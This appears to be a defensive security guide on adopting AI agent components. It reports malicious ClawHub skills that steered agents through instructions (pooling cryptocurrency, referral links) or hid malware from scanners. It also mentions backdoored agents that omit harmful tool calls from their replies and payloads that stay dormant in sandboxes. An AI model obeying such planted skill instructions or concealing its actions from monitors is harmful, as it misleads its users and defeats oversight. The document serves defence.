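Unit 42 studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. The security company JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May. The fourth was money-radar, with its referral links. The fifth, letssendit, made agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

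The screening let through a trick that had been public for more than three months and left up a skill that another company had already exposed. Money-radar and letssendit did their harm through plain instructions. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it warned that they were "not a silver bullet" and would miss attacks of this kind.

Unit 42 reports five malicious skills that ClawHub missed but not how many ClawHub blocked, so we can't calculate the share it misses. Five misses would be 10% of the total if ClawHub blocked 45 malicious skills in those months, but 0.5% if it blocked 995. Unit 42 may also have overlooked some malicious skills, and it doesn't report how many skills it examined.

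A human audit in *After the Party* comes closer to providing a rate. Two reviewers judged 180 skills from a pool of 276 without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The percentages here are estimates for the whole pool. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human attention, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers thought 24% needed attention. These figures don't measure missed malware, because a skill could need attention for other reasons, such as a privacy concern. The pool also contained only skills that hadn't changed since March, which may not be typical.

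According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a "Pass" verdict on ClawHub means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk. *ClawHub Security Signals* reports that ClawScan labelled 37.8% of 67,453 skills suspicious and only 0.3% malicious. A team that refused every suspicious skill would lose more than a third of the marketplace, including a controller for Roku television devices by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer. That skill was genuine, but it could also take commands through channels that its description didn't properly disclose.

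### Adopting a component in eight steps

The team with the coding agent therefore needs its own checks. The table lists them in order, starting with those needed to make the later results meaningful. The costs are rough estimates for a small team.

| Step | What the team can claim afterwards | Main cost | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | It knows what it installed and what each part can reach | A few hours, then upkeep | Parts that the publisher didn't list or that load later |
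| Pinning | The files it runs are the ones it approved | Updates no longer arrive automatically | Whether those files are safe |
| Origin checks | The files came from the expected publisher's account or key | Minutes per component | The publisher's intentions, or whether a thief had control |
| Static scan | The scanner found none of the patterns it looks for | Reviewing false alarms | Unfamiliar attacks, and anything fetched later |
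| Sandbox run with false credentials | The component didn't visibly steal the decoys in these runs | A day or so to set up, less for each later component | What happens when an untested trigger occurs |
| Behavioural tests | Harmful actions are rare on requests like those tested | Writing tests and running the model thousands of times | How the model reacts to other requests |
| Limited release | Nobody noticed harm in a certain number of real sessions | Slower adoption and closer supervision | Rare, delayed or well-hidden harm |
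| Fresh review at each update | The new version has passed the same checks | Repeated work | Whatever the same checks missed the first time |

The inventory covers the model files, loading library, agent program, tool server, skills and editor extensions. For each one, the team records the publisher, the version, and the data and credentials it can access. When the malicious versions of LiteLLM were reported, a team with such an inventory could have checked in minutes whether it had one of them and which keys to replace. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to require bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software, and these can supply part of the inventory.

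The team pins the Qwen model to a commit, records the skills' hashes and uses a lockfile for packages. It should also keep its own copies of everything it approved. During the research for *After the Party*, the public repository of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, so anyone relying on it could not have compared an update with an older version. The Australian guidance recommends a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. If the email server runs on someone else's machines, the team can't pin it, but can either run its own copy or accept that the operator may change the server without notice.

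To check origin, the team looks up each publisher in official documentation and verifies any signature. It then scans the files on an isolated machine before anything opens them. It should treat any file the scanner skipped as unchecked, since one of Unit 42's five skills got through that way. For now, ClawHub rejects compiled Python files because one of its scanners can't read them.

### A sandbox run with false credentials

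False credentials make theft easier to recognise, because no honest component has a reason to send them to a stranger. The test goes like this:

1. The team sets up a disposable machine with no access to its real accounts or internal network.
2. It plants decoys, such as a cloud key, a password file and a mailbox full of invented messages.
3. It runs the component's documented tasks and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. The tasks should include the less obvious ones, such as filling in a form with the PDF skill.
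4. It compares the record with the documentation. Reading a decoy may be innocent, because a password manager has to read passwords. Sending one anywhere except the service it belongs to is strong evidence of theft.

To check an email server, the team can send test messages from a separate account and compare the requested recipients with those in the mail provider's log. The first message would have exposed the malicious version of postmark-mcp. The previous version was not malicious and would have passed.

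*ClawHub Security Signals* calls sandbox testing the most accurate signal of a skill's risk, but says it is too demanding to use easily across a whole registry. A team with one tool server and two skills has much less to test, but sandbox testing still can't rule out a payload that activates only at a later date or stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

### Tests, limited release and updates

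In behavioural tests of the model, the team gives the agent realistic tasks in the sandbox and varies the date, language and type of project. The team reads the tool calls as well as the replies, because a backdoored agent may not mention a harmful call in its reply. If 3,000 independent requests produce no harmful call, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of harmful calls for requests of that kind. The Australian guidance recommends repeating such tests periodically, but warns that a comparison with earlier results is invalid if someone has tampered with the data behind them.

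In the limited release, a few developers use the agent on projects without customer data. If five developers each start ten sessions a day for two working weeks, they produce 500 sessions. If the team sees no harm in any of them, the upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions is 0.6%, provided that somebody would have noticed the harm. Sessions by the same five people are also less varied than the calculation assumes. The team can then widen access gradually. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends this approach, according to *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

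When an update arrives, the team compares its files, tool descriptions and permissions with the approved version. This may take only minutes for a skill or a small tool server. Comparing a model's old and new weights doesn't show people how its behaviour has changed, so the team has to repeat the behavioural tests.

### Limiting the harm a component can do

Some measures reduce the damage from an attack even if every check has missed it. The most general is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs. The PDF skill, for example, can run without a network connection and with access to only one folder.

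*After the Party* found signs of running system commands in 58% of 64,324 readable skills and signs of network access in 57%. These figures come mostly from matching patterns in the text, so a web address in the instructions could count as network access. Even so, blocking both system commands and network access would probably break a large share of skills.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen key. If a key expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. Short lifetimes protect much less against automated attacks. The malware that hit TanStack used a stolen credential within the same build, and a malicious component that keeps running on the team's machine may be able to take each new key as it arrives.

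Outbound network limits allow connections only to approved addresses. They would have stopped the malware in LiteLLM from sending secrets to its look-alike address, because a program compares names exactly. They probably wouldn't have helped against the malware in Nx, which uploaded stolen data to GitHub, a site most development teams have to allow.

The team can also require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, making a payment, publishing a package or emailing a new address. People are more likely to read each request if few actions need approval. Something outside the agent program has to enforce the requirement, because malware that starts the agent may be able to choose the agent's settings.

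All these measures are less effective against a component that misuses access it needs. Suppose the team allows the email server only to send messages, gives it a key that lasts an hour and restricts it to the mail provider's address. A hidden blind copy like postmark-mcp's would still leave through the approved connection with a valid key. If the team doesn't check the finished message, it can still limit the loss by using the server only for test reports, so that an outsider receives nothing else. Similarly, someone who lets an agent trade cryptocurrency can give it a separate wallet with a small balance, which wouldn't prevent a scheme like letssendit but would cap the loss.

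### Monitoring the agent at work

Monitoring continues after testing ends, so it can catch a payload whose trigger occurs only later. A monitor records what the agent and its components do, compares each action with the user's request or with normal behaviour, then blocks the action, alerts someone or just keeps the record. The monitor tested in *SilentCall* blocked harmful tool calls before they ran.

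According to TechInformed, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its tool calls, memory use and privilege changes. It also recommends keeping human-readable logs of tool use rather than relying on the agent's own summaries.

Unit 42 recommends comparing a skill's outgoing connections with its documentation, which works best for components with a narrow function. A PDF skill that contacts an unfamiliar server deserves immediate attention, but a coding agent may legitimately contact a dozen new sites in a day while looking for documentation.

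A team can use logs to find out what an attack reached, even if nobody noticed it at the time. Postmark-mcp's users had to search their email records to find out which passwords and keys had been exposed. This only works if the team stores the logs where the agent and its tools can't change them. In a sheet on the Model Context Protocol, the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed weaknesses including limited audit logging, poor approval procedures and gaps in how systems manage access tokens, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

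### The objection that reviews delay security fixes

Reviewing every update before installing it means the team runs software with known flaws for longer. This delay is a serious risk because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Australian guidance recommends that organisations both test each new model version before use and keep their software patched, and it leaves them to decide which measures matter most in their own case.

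Suppose a known flaw gives attackers a 0.5% chance of breaking in each day. Waiting three days to install the fix would expose a team to about a 1.5% chance of a break-in. If one update in 10,000 is malicious, installing the fix immediately carries a 0.01% chance of installing malware. Unless a malicious update would do more than about 150 times as much damage as a break-in, the team should install the fix at once. Delaying a routine update that fixes nothing urgent does almost no harm, so even a small chance of malware is a good reason to wait.

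A team should review urgent security fixes faster than other updates. It can compare the new files with the old ones, scan them, do a short sandbox run on the same day and finish the other checks after installation. Until the fix is installed, the team may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature. A mention of security in the release notes isn't enough to justify the faster review, because an attacker can write those notes. The team should look for an advisory on the maintainers' official site or in a public vulnerability database.

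This only partly answers the objection. Some fixes come out before any advisory, so the team may hold them back without knowing they're urgent. The team also can't read every change in hundreds of packages, so it will have to rely on automated scans and a short delay for most of them.

### What organisations actually do

No survey with a published sample appears to have measured how many organisations take these steps. The Australian guidance cites a survey in which most organisations reported AI-related data leaks, but that survey measured incidents, not precautions.

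Few publishers on Hugging Face signed their commits when researchers last counted, and most models' bills of materials lacked basic information. On ClawHub, *After the Party* found that 99.5% of 65,175 skills had at least one automated review status in June 2026, but only 1.7% had a comment from a user, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. A team that installs a typical skill therefore has no public sign that another person has examined it, although companies may well review skills privately without leaving a comment.

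Awareness of the law also seems low. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone has an interest in the subject because it sells security products to companies that have to comply, but the survey isn't its own. Producers unfamiliar with the act may still check their suppliers.

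### What government guidance recommends

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten general practices, then adds measures for particular risks, such as data and models from outside suppliers. Its recommendations include the following:

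- Organisations should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it digitally when they do.
- They should keep a signed record of every change, to which people can add entries but not alter old ones.
- Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision.
- Before using someone else's model, they should ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data.

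The word "known" makes the last of these much weaker, because a developer who never looked for poisoned data could sign the certificate honestly. The certificate may still be useful in a contract, where it gives the customer a claim against a supplier who knew the data was poisoned.

All of this is advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but doesn't require them to follow it.

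The guidance also refers to two publications from the US standards agency NIST: SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls, and the AI Risk Management Framework, which the guidance recommends for repeated assessments of data risks. The framework is voluntary, though a customer may require it in a contract. A private company can use it to organise its checks, but following it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

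Guidance on agents, also advisory, came a year later. CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May, together with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide recommends getting components from trusted registries, limiting agents to an approved list of tools and keeping bills of materials for agent systems. Later that month, NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concluded that ordinary controls such as authentication and input checks are still necessary for systems that use the protocol, but don't adequately address the new risks of AI agents.

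### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell products with digital elements, including software, in the EU to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Such incidents can include someone introducing or running malicious code in the product, according to TechTarget.

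The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

Stewards, the act's term for organisations that support open-source projects, must also report, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

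The 24 hours start when the manufacturer learns of the problem, for example from a customer's complaint or a news report. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's commentary, explains that manufacturers must report problems they learn about, even in products they no longer support, but don't have to search all their old products for them.

The example team's duty depends on what the team sells and where. If it sells software in the EU and discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that malicious code from a library is running in its product, it would probably have to send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a full notification by 9:00 on Thursday. It could hardly meet these deadlines without an inventory of what the product contains. If a malicious skill stole files from one developer's laptop but did not affect the product's security, this duty would probably not apply, though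 others might, such as duties under data protection law.

The reporting rules don't require the team to test a skill in a sandbox or search a model for backdoors before using it. The act's wider security requirements for products take effect in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.
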